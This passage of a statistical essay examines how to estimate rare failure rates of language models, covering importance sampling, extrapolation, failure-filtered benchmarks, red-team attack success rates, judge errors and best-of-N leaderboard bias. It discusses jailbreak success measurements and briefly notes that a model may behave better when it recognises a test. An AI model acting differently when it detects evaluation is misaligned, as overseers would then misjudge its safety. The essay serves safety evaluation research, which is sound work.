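If the original model produces a failing response with probability *p* and the altered model produces it with probability *q*, each occurrence in the altered model's sample counts *p*/*q* times, so the response contributes *p* on average. The *q* cancels, just as the inclusion probability does with sampling weights. The estimate is unbiased whatever causes the failures, as long as the altered model gives non-zero probability to every failing response the original could produce.

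Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested importance sampling on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each. Importance sampling matched the rates from these large direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. It could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws, whereas 500 direct draws would usually contain no compliant answers.

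The comparison provides little evidence about rarer failures. It excluded requests with no failures in 10,000 direct draws, so a request with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have been included only if it happened to fail at least once, making its direct estimate at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are far below the rates the researchers could check. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate was 5 in a trillion, but for a rewording with the same meaning it was 1.5 in 1,000. Phi-4 may be that sensitive to wording, but the altered model may also have missed the most likely harmful answers to the original request.

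### When the altered model misses a kind of failure

A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) illustrates the danger with a toy case. A model calls its user a "numbskull" in one answer per million and a "buffoon" in one per 100,000, so its insult rate is 1.1 in 100,000. Suppose that the altered model says "numbskull" in 20% of its answers but "buffoon" no more often than before, and that each insult is a single possible response.

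In 1,000 draws, the evaluator sees about 200 numbskulls, each with a weight of 0.000005, and estimates a rate of 1 in a million. This is 11 times too low, and her 95% interval is only about 0.88 to 1.12 in a million. About 99% of batches look like this. In the remaining 1%, a buffoon appears with a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which is 91 times too high. The average over all batches is correct, as with Basu's elephants, but the estimate from any single batch is far from the true rate.

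Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error in a formula for the variance:

Variance = (*μ*²/*k*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

Here *μ* is the true failure rate, *r* is the altered model's failure rate, and *D* measures how unevenly the alteration amplifies different failures. *D* is zero if every failure becomes more likely by the same factor. In the toy case, the first term in the brackets is 4 and the second is about 82,600. For direct sampling, the brackets would total about 90,900. Although the altered model insults its user in a fifth of its answers, using it requires only 9% fewer draws than direct sampling.

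One common safeguard is to mix some of the original model into the altered one. Angell and colleagues mix the two at every token, which guarantees that no possible response has a probability of zero. But small differences at each token multiply, so with an equal mixture, the weight of a 20-token response can still be as high as 2^20, about a million. Mixing whole responses is safer, because if a tenth of the draws come from the original model, no weight can exceed 10. Even this would not help in the toy case, where a weight of 1 is already far larger than the rate of 1.1 in 100,000.

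Yang and colleagues train the altered model to produce the event more often while penalizing it for departing from the original. They strengthen the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven. They need no examples of the event to train the model, which is an advantage when the event almost never happens.

The method was tested on 319 events and two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the response. Estimates for these events can be checked accurately because the model gives the token's probability at every step, even if the token never appears. For 50-token responses from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 draws to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of repetitions, while direct sampling needed about 92 million.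 Even including training, the method used about 950 times less computation.

The method saved much less computation for events that required three tokens in any order. The largest saving was 11-fold, for an event with a probability of about 4 in a million. For the most common of these events (0.66%), the method used about 146 times as much computation as direct sampling. Harmful answers can also take many forms, so these results are probably a better guide to safety testing than the single-token ones.

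Liu, Didier and colleagues draw many responses in parallel from the original model rather than an altered one. Their method pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished responses into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies responses in some groups, drops responses in others, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished responses look dangerous. The method might continue 50 copies from that group, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 responses from the other group, each with a weight of 0.0196. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups. But a response that looks harmless at first and later fails still has a large weight, so poor grouping brings back much of the noise.

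### Rare prompts

All these estimates are for a fixed prompt. A failure rate of 1 in 10 million across conversations could mean that every prompt has that rate, or that 1 prompt in 100,000 produces failures 1% of the time. Redrawing responses helps in the first case, but in the second the evaluator also has to find the dangerous prompts.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argued that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and called for estimates that do not depend on finding an input that causes a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared methods for a simplified version of the problem, estimating the chance that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. Importance sampling over inputs worked best, although it depends on finding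 inputs that produce the target token. For the rarest targets, it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). The method also requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody knows for real users' prompts.

An evaluator who generates the questions herself knows their sampling probabilities. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. Failures clustered strongly. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers repeatedly shifted their sampling towards values that appeared in failed questions, then weighted the results to estimate the failure rate under uniform sampling. The largest saving over uniform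 sampling was 156-fold, but many were between one- and sixfold, and the smallest were where failures were spread out.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. On one template, the three tested models failed between 0.025% and 0.061% of the time, which is 25 to 61 times the five-nines rate. On another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 2.59% of the time. Some other combinations of model and template produced no failures in a million draws, which gives a 99% upper bound of 5.3 failures in a million. The draws came from a stored set of 16 to 40 answers per question, so this bound applies only to those answers, not to new ones.

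### Extending a curve

The model-based alternative is to measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate. Pernice and Aranguri blend the token probabilities of a model and a less safe variant, using a parameter to set the mix. They found that when the failure rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as they moved the parameter towards the original model. For instance, if the rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over equal steps, extending the line gives a rate of 1 in 10 million after four more steps.

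The prediction is right only if the logarithm keeps falling at the same pace all the way to the original model. In the toy case it doesn't, because numbskulls become rarer along the path but buffoons do not. The true curve flattens near 1 in 100,000, while the fitted line continues down to 1 in a million. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere.

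They tested the method on the model Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to distinguish requests with at least one failure in 100,000 draws from those with none. Extrapolation matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer draws, and it outperformed importance sampling. But the measure of success depends only on how the method ranks the requests. Estimates that were all ten times too low would have scored just as well, so this result does not show that the estimated rates are accurate.

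### Both estimates from one batch

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, test the rates directly in models based on Qwen3-8B that they had trained to write more secure code. Their dial reverses the effect of that training, and they turn it until insecure code becomes common. They use a scan that needs no grading to help choose a setting where failures are frequent but the curve has not begun to level off, then grade 1,024 responses at that one setting.

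A single setting is enough because each failure also provides information about the slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, and the token probabilities show how quickly each of these changes as the dial turns. The average of these changes, on a logarithmic scale, over the sampled failures estimates the slope of the whole curve:

Extrapolated rate = (rate at the chosen setting) × exp(−distance × slope)

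In the introductory example, 124 of the 1,024 responses failed (12.1%) at a distance of 4.5 from the model before security training. With a slope of 2, the estimated failure rate for that model would be about 1.5 in 100,000. With a slope of 2.2, it would be 0.6 in 100,000, so overestimating the slope by 10% would more than halve the estimate.

The same 124 failures also give an importance-sampling estimate, because the evaluator knows their probabilities under both models. One batch therefore gives both a design-based and a model-based estimate of the same failure rate.

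Across 41 cases where direct sampling had found at least five failures, 37 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of the direct rate. The rates went down to a few in 100,000. Failures in short pieces of code took only one form, and both kinds of estimate did well. For whole functions, which can fail in several ways, the results depended on coverage, the share of the failures in the direct sample whose exact program also appeared in the altered model's batch. These are seven of the twelve cases:

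| Coverage | Direct failure rate | Extrapolated rate ÷ direct rate | Importance-sampling rate ÷ direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 94% | 0.009% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

With low coverage, importance sampling estimates were sometimes too high or too low by a factor of ten or more, as in the toy case. In the first row, the 95% interval was narrow but far too low, running from 0.8% to 2% of the direct rate. With high coverage, importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation.

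The second and third rows come from one task at two stages of training. The training had taught the model to use a safe function for loading files. All 13 failures in the direct samples used this function but failed a test because they did not handle one kind of error. The training had changed which failures remained, so the failures that the altered model amplified did not represent them well. The accuracy of the extrapolated estimate in the second row was probably partly luck.

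The best dial setting also differs between the methods. In a separate experiment with 35 cases, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the dial one unit further towards failure. Only 6 extrapolated estimates came within a factor of three, because the curve had started to level off. Importance sampling still worked well at two units. At three, its median error was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was too low by a factor of 283. A single response had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at the previous setting, and that response did not appear in the new batch.

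### From test-sized to deployment-sized samples

Extrapolation can also run across prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test queries to forecast the most dangerous query in a much larger set. For each test query they measure the probability *p* that it produces a given harmful output, and convert this into a score *s* = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the following line should fit the highest scores:

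log(share of queries with a score above *s*) = *a* × *s* + *b*

The line's coefficients, *a* and *b*, are fitted to the ten highest scores. With 1,000 queries, those scores cover the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the line is then extended to predict the score that one query in 100,000 would exceed.

For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of tests on the most dangerous query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text or keyword, which takes little compute but does not count other ways of giving the same information.

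Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show that the method usually forecasts too high, which is the safer error. It can forecast too low when the test set misses a rare group of dangerous queries. For example, if one query in 3,000 belongs to such a group, a test set of 900 has a 74% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 would contain about 30. They also examined several risk scores on real conversations and found that the shape of the tail varied too much between scores and sample sizes for any single correction to work for all of them.

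Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Deployment simulation tries to meet this assumption by reusing past conversations. Angell and colleagues made the same kind of forecast from their importance-sampling estimates, using 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They put 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in the test set and accurately forecast the highest risk among the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had rewordings in both sets. Forecasting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

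### What one batch can test

In importance sampling, the evaluator can guarantee non-zero probabilities by mixing in the original model, so she does not need to test for them. She can also check how many failures the batch contains and how unequal their weights are. An estimate that depends mostly on one response is unreliable, but equal weights do not show that the batch covers every important kind of failure. In the toy case, 99% of batches contain only numbskulls with identical weights, so they get the best possible result on this check. Yang and colleagues state that the observed weights cannot guarantee coverage of failures nobody has seen. Reichherzer and colleagues could measure coverage only because they had large direct samples to compare with.

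When extrapolating, an evaluator can use the batch to calculate the slope's sampling error and estimate how sharply the curve bends at the chosen setting. An evaluator who measures several settings can also check whether a straight line fits the results. These checks do not cover the range between the last measured setting and the original model, where failures are too rare to observe.

Comparing the two estimates from one batch is more informative, because they depend on different assumptions. In the first row of the table they differ by a factor of about 100, so an evaluator with no direct sample would know that at least one was wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both estimates can be wrong for the same reason. This happens in the toy case, where both methods usually give 1 in a million, which is 11 times too low.

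Sampling directly from the original model provides a check that doesn't depend on the altered model. In the toy case, 300,000 direct draws would contain about 3.3 insults on average, but the two estimates imply only 0.3. For a failure estimated at 1 in 10 million, however, 300,000 draws without a failure only rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the estimate.

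## Can tests chosen for their results yield a failure rate?

An evaluator who looks for failures by drawing responses from an altered model knows how likely each response was and can weight it accordingly. Evaluators often look for failures without such probabilities, letting the results influence what ends up in the sample. They test a topic again because the first result looked bad, keep questions because models got them wrong, revise an attack until it works, or publish the best of several runs. An analyst can still recover a failure rate from some of these samples, mainly when the evaluator has kept all the results that guided her choices.

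### Testing again after a failure

Suppose a chatbot fails 20% of requests in some category, such as legal advice. An evaluator tests the category once, and tests it again only if the first test fails. Writing θ for the failure rate, there are three possible records:

| Record | Likelihood | Probability when θ = 0.2 | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 − θ | 0.80 | 0% |
| Fail, then pass | θ(1 − θ) | 0.16 | 50% |
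| Fail, then fail | θ² | 0.04 | 100% |

The observed rate averages 12% (0.16 × 50% + 0.04 × 100%), well below the true 20%. The evaluator retests a category only after it fails its first test, so the second test can lower the category's observed rate, usually from 100% to 50%, but can never raise it. If the evaluator retested only after a pass, the average would be 28%.

The rule does not affect the likelihood. Given the first result, the rule determines whether there is a second test, so it contributes a factor of 1 whatever θ is. An evaluator who had planned two tests and saw a failure and then a pass would have the same likelihood, θ(1 − θ). The decision to retest depends only on a recorded result, which satisfies Rubin's conditions, so a Bayesian can leave the rule out of the analysis.

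If the prior is correct, the Bayesian estimate equals the average true rate of all the categories with the same record, though it may be wrong on average for a particular category. Suppose there are 100 categories, of which half never fail and half fail 40% of the time. On average, 80 categories pass their first test. Of these, 30 can fail, so the average true rate among the 80 is 15%. The 20 that fail the test all have a true rate of 40%. A Bayesian who knows this mix reports 15% for each category that passed and 40% for each that failed. Across all 100 categories, these estimates average 20%, which is the correct overall rate.

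The mean of the categories' observed rates is 14%, which is too low. Pooling all the tests gives 28 failures in 120, or 23.3%, which is too high because the categories that fail get more tests. Pooling would give 20% if every category had the same rate. An analyst who does not know the mix can use the first tests alone, since the rule did not influence them. This gives 20 failures in 100 tests but discards the second tests.

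Both remedies require the first results. Suppose the evaluator had tried each category informally, written formal tests only for the 20 that failed, and reported only those tests. The formal tests would show a failure rate of 40%, but only the evaluator would know that the categories had been chosen because they failed.

Educational testing has the same problem, because examinees often receive different questions. In *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn call the selection of questions internal when it depends on earlier answers in the same test, and external when it depends on a separate variable, such as the examinee's level of education. Under Rubin's conditions, the analyst can ignore internal selection if she analyses all the answers that influenced it. With external selection, she generally needs the separate variable.

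### Adaptive benchmarks

Adaptive benchmarks use internal selection to test language models with fewer questions. They rely on item response theory, which assigns an ability to each model, and a difficulty and a discrimination to each question. In a common version:

Probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

After each answer, the software updates the ability estimate and picks the most informative remaining question. Among questions with the same discrimination, that is the one where the model's estimated chance of answering correctly is closest to 50%. Strong models therefore get hard questions and weak models get easy ones, and both may answer about half correctly, so the raw score is almost useless. To estimate accuracy on the full benchmark, the analyst has to put the estimated ability into the formula for every question and average the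 results.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, cut the number of questions by up to 90% in this way. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they used 41 of the 5,600 questions to estimate the full-set ability scores with an average error of 0.157. For a question with a discrimination of 1 and an even chance of a correct answer, that error changes the predicted chance by about four percentage points. This is accurate enough for many rankings, but far too coarse to estimate a failure rate of 0.3%.

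Results can also determine when testing stops. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a method that tests close competitors longer than clearly separated ones. The method needed 32% fewer items than fixed-length adaptive tests. Like the retesting rule, such a stopping rule leaves the likelihood unchanged if the analyst has every result used to decide when to stop.

The savings depend on the item response model and good estimates of each question's difficulty. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that an adaptive subset may not represent the full benchmark without a suitable correction, and that some methods need well-calibrated historical data. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a set of calibrated questions may not exist for new benchmarks or safety-critical tasks. These problems are worse when failures are rare, because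 the most informative questions are those the AI fails half the time. An estimate for ordinary requests would then depend on the shape of the item response curve far from most of the data.

Ability is also a different estimand from accuracy. Li and colleagues found that models with identical accuracy could have different estimated abilities, and that 23% to 31% of more than 3,000 models moved by over ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. They interpret this as finer discrimination between models, but it could equally mean that the statistical model used to estimate ability fits some AI models poorly. The rankings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

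### Questions that survive because models fail them

Some benchmarks keep only the questions that models got wrong, unlike an adaptive benchmark, which keeps every answer. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions described in a paper of the same name (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A question went on to human review only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions, and reviewers chose the final set from these.

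To see what this does to a score, suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question in one half of a pool and a 10% chance for each question in the other half. Its expected accuracy is 50%. The organizers run the model once and keep the questions it fails, which are 10% of the easy half and 90% of the hard half. Easy questions then make up a tenth of the kept set, and the expected accuracy on a fresh run is:

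0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%

The same model scores 50% on the pool, 0% on the kept questions in the run used to select them, and 18% on those questions in a new run.

The rise from 0% to 18% is regression to the mean. Some of the questions the model failed were ones it usually gets right. A developer that retests only the prompts its chatbot failed can mistake this for progress, because 18% of them would pass even if an update had changed nothing. The developer should compare the new version with a second run of the old version on the same prompts. It should also retest prompts that passed the first time, since the update may have broken some of them.

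Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". The models in their main results scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 13.4% (o3-mini, on text questions only). They attribute the non-zero scores to noise, since a model can fail a question once and guess it correctly later. They also warn against reading much into small changes near zero. For models that were not used in the filtering, real differences in ability could also explain some of the scores.

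If the organizers published every attempt and every discarded question, an analyst could estimate accuracy on all the submitted questions. The estimate would still apply only to those questions, because nobody drew them from a defined population of academic questions. Contributors chose what to submit, with a $500,000 prize fund for the questions that were kept.

Filtering by failure also selects for bad questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and models fail all of them, while they fail 15% of the rest. Wrong keys would then make up 26% of the questions that reach human review. The exam's reviewers evidently missed some bad questions. On *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version of the exam, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average than on the original. They gained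 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, has since replaced the exam in its index of model capabilities with a refined version of 1,000 questions.

### Which models the filter affects

The filter can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model also has an expected accuracy of 50% on the pool, but its chance of answering each question correctly is unrelated to the first model's. It would still score 50% on the kept questions, so the filter would turn a tie into a 32-point lead for the second model. If its chances matched the first model's on every question, it would score 18% too. The size of the distortion depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap.

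Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets and tested 18 language models on the remaining examples. They used each model in turn as the filter, removing examples whose labels simple classifiers could predict from the model's internal representations. Stronger filters generally made the remaining examples harder for every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The ranking changed with the choice of filter, and models did much worse when they shared a base model with the filter. The filters also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed.

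Newer benchmarks often filter questions with a panel of models. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model's own vote on such a panel cannot raise its score, provided the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Suppose a four-model panel keeps a question if fewer than half its members answer correctly. The fourth model's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. In that case, the panel removes the question if the fourth model answers correctly and keeps it otherwise.

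Li measured the size of this penalty with stored results from BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and MMLU:

| Benchmark | Models on the panel | Points lost through a model's own vote |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 |

About a third of the BigCodeBench penalty carried over to answers that were not counted as votes. With panels of eight, models lost 4.05 points on the answers that were counted and 1.24 points on their answers to the same tasks in another prompt format. When four of the eight panel members came from one family, other models in that family also lost 0.66 points relative to a panel with only one member from it.

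Selecting questions by a panel's results seems to change later models' scores more than their order. Li compared systems on all MMLU questions and on those that MMLU-Pro retained. Among 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, about as many as with random subsets. Weaker systems changed order more often because their scores on the retained questions were close to guessing. Li found 36 statistically significant reversals, and in every one the system that fell behind was a descendant of two Llama 2 models, whose family had held four of the panel's eight votes. A later review also removed questions from MMLU-Pro, so the panel may not have caused all of these changes.

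*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical safety, compared models from the families used in its filtering with three outside models. It found a large difference and attributed it to the strong Claude and GPT models in the first group. But the comparison included no outside models of similar ability, so it cannot separate the effect of filtering from differences in model quality.

### What an attack success rate estimates

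Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, usually choose each attempt based on how earlier ones went. They often summarize the results as an attack success rate. This is usually the share of goals achieved, such as obtaining instructions for a phishing website, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, and one goal may take many attempts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate means little until the evaluator says what it estimates. The evaluator has to state a distribution of goals, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's information and resources), and a criterion for success. The estimand is the probability that an attack under those conditions succeeds for a goal drawn from that distribution. Two attack success rates are comparable only if their estimands are comparable and each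 rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.

An evaluator can combine adaptive search with random sampling by drawing goals at random from a list, running the same attack procedure on each, and treating each whole search as one trial. The search can be as adaptive as she likes, because it affects the outcome for a goal and not which goals are in the sample. She must not drop goals that turn out to be difficult or add ones that look promising.

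An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which one attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded for 89% of goals and a competing attack for 31%. The first attack generated 392 responses per goal and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. The second was judged on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The two rates therefore do not show which attack is more effective.

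Without any attack, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 83% of 160 harmful requests at least once in 50 tries, at a setting that makes its responses more random. In an earlier study of 17 attacks, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best attack had an 88% success rate against this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is uncertain, but much of the apparent effectiveness of these attacks may come from repeated tries.

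Repetition can change a comparison between settings. In another of their experiments, making the responses more random left the success rate for single responses at about 20%, except at the most extreme settings, but raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Suppose one request has a 40% chance of success on each try and another has none. The average is 20%, but with repeated tries almost certainly only the first will succeed. If both have a 20% chance, the average is the same, but both will almost certainly succeed at least once.

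The opposite rule, which requires consistent success, has just as large an effect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 simple prompts, chosen partly because a leading model's failure would be surprising. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly in single attempts. They scored 100% when one success per family of related prompts was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently.

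Developers do not always publish enough to convert one kind of rate into another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which lists 4 harmful results among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful result, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

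### Errors by the judge

Even when two equally safe models are tested with the same goals and number of attempts, the judge's errors can make their measured rates differ. As in the Rogan-Gladen correction, the measured rate depends on *r*, the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f*, the share of other responses that it wrongly marks as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If *r* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 for the first model, and *r* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.30 for the second, the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so evaluators need to measure both kinds of error separately for each model.

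There is some evidence of such differences in practice. In an earlier study, the judges often marked a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may also produce confused responses that a judge wrongly counts as successes, which would make those attacks look more effective than they are.

The goals themselves may not match the stated distribution. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten of the set's requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly acceptable requests. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

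### What an unsuccessful attack shows

If red-teamers find nothing, the model may be safe or their methods may be too weak. Kaur measures the evidence by comparing two hypotheses, that the model is dangerous and that it is acceptable. Write *q*₁ for the chance that a trial produces a failure if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ for the chance if it is acceptable. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the odds that the model is dangerous change by this factor:

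((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))^*n*

For an evaluator who starts with a 50% probability that the model is dangerous, Kaur's illustrative values give:

| Trials, all without a failure | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts | 1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% |
| One red-teaming campaign | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| One red-teaming campaign | 90% | 85% | 40% |

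A fixed set of prompts can provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. A skilled campaign can provide much more evidence with a single trial, but only if it would usually fail against an acceptable model. The last two campaigns succeed equally often against dangerous models, but one provides far more evidence because it succeeds less often against acceptable ones.

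The evaluator therefore needs to measure *q*₁ on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red-teamers succeed against them. The measurement also needs enough trials. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against the reference model, the 95% interval for *q*₁ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If *q*₁ were 55% and *q*₀ were still 10%, one unsuccessful campaign would reduce the probability of danger only to 33%.

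Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because it requires a reference model that everyone agrees is acceptable. That model must also resemble the target in the ways that matter to an attacker. The estimate of *q*₁ will be too high if the target behaves better when it recognises a test.

An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each in response to the last, has run one campaign, which counts as a single trial. Treating the prompts as 100 independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence. For a second independent trial, someone who does not know what the first expert learned would have to start afresh.

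How much a single failure matters depends on the question. One failure in 520 prompts supports a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, since a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. But one reproducible example is enough to show that the model can produce a dangerous output, which no number of clean results could rule out.

### When finding a failure is enough

Many red-teamers would say their job is to find failures so that someone can fix them, or to show how bad the worst case is. Neither requires a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their argument.

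Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, first with 5 responses per prompt and then with 150. The share of unsafe responses barely changed (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate, yet they missed about half the prompts known to produce unsafe responses.

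They also trained a classifier on the first results to predict which of the 4,923 apparently safe prompts would fail with more responses. Of the tenth it ranked riskiest, 40.8% failed at least once in the second run, compared with 16.0% of all 4,923. An evaluator looking for failures should start with those prompts, but their failure rate would not estimate the rate for the whole set. Human and automated labels agreed on only 80% of a sample of responses, so some of these failures are probably grading errors.

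Broadwater (2026) argues in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that adaptive stress tests of a few hand-picked prompts do not give interpretable failure rates, and instead samples a fixed number of responses to prompts from every risk category.

The defence of red-teaming is sound as long as the team claims only what it found. If any successful attack would block a release, the developer doesn't need to know how often the attack works. But developers also use red-teaming to claim that a new model is harder to attack, or that an extensive search found nothing serious. The first claim requires comparable rates, and the second requires some evidence that the search would have found a serious problem if there were one.

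An evaluator also needs to be careful when putting a number on a worst case. The highest true success rate among the attacks she tried is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. The highest observed rate can be an overestimate even for the attack that produced it. Suppose she tries 100 attacks 20 times each, and every one has a true success rate of 5%. There is an 80% chance that at least one attack will succeed four or more times, giving it an observed rate of at least 20%. Running that attack again on its own would show whether its high rate was luck.

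### Publishing the best of several results

Developers can benefit from the same kind of luck when they test several versions of a model and publish the best score. If *N* versions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, then:

Expected best score = true score + *c* × standard error

The multiplier *c* is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The published margin of error is usually computed as if only one version had been tested, so it does not reflect this bias.

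In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of allowing this. The site shows users answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. The researchers found that some developers could test many private versions and publish only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard.

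As a test, researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger model, which the researchers considered similarly good, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals for the identical models overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer still benefits from publishing the higher of two noisy scores. The intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The higher of two identical versions' scores would then be 6 points above their true score on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 22 points above it.

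The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary variance, and put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is fair when the versions really differ, because part of the winner's lead is then genuine. The simulation by Singh and colleagues allowed for such differences, so its gains do not measure bias alone.

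LMArena's main defence is that new votes after release remove the bias. If the score gives old and new votes equal weight, a model with 2,000 votes before release would need another 2,000 to halve the bias. Using only votes cast after release would remove it immediately. LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. This threshold seems too high, since by the formula, testing ten versions already produces about three quarters of the bias from testing 27.

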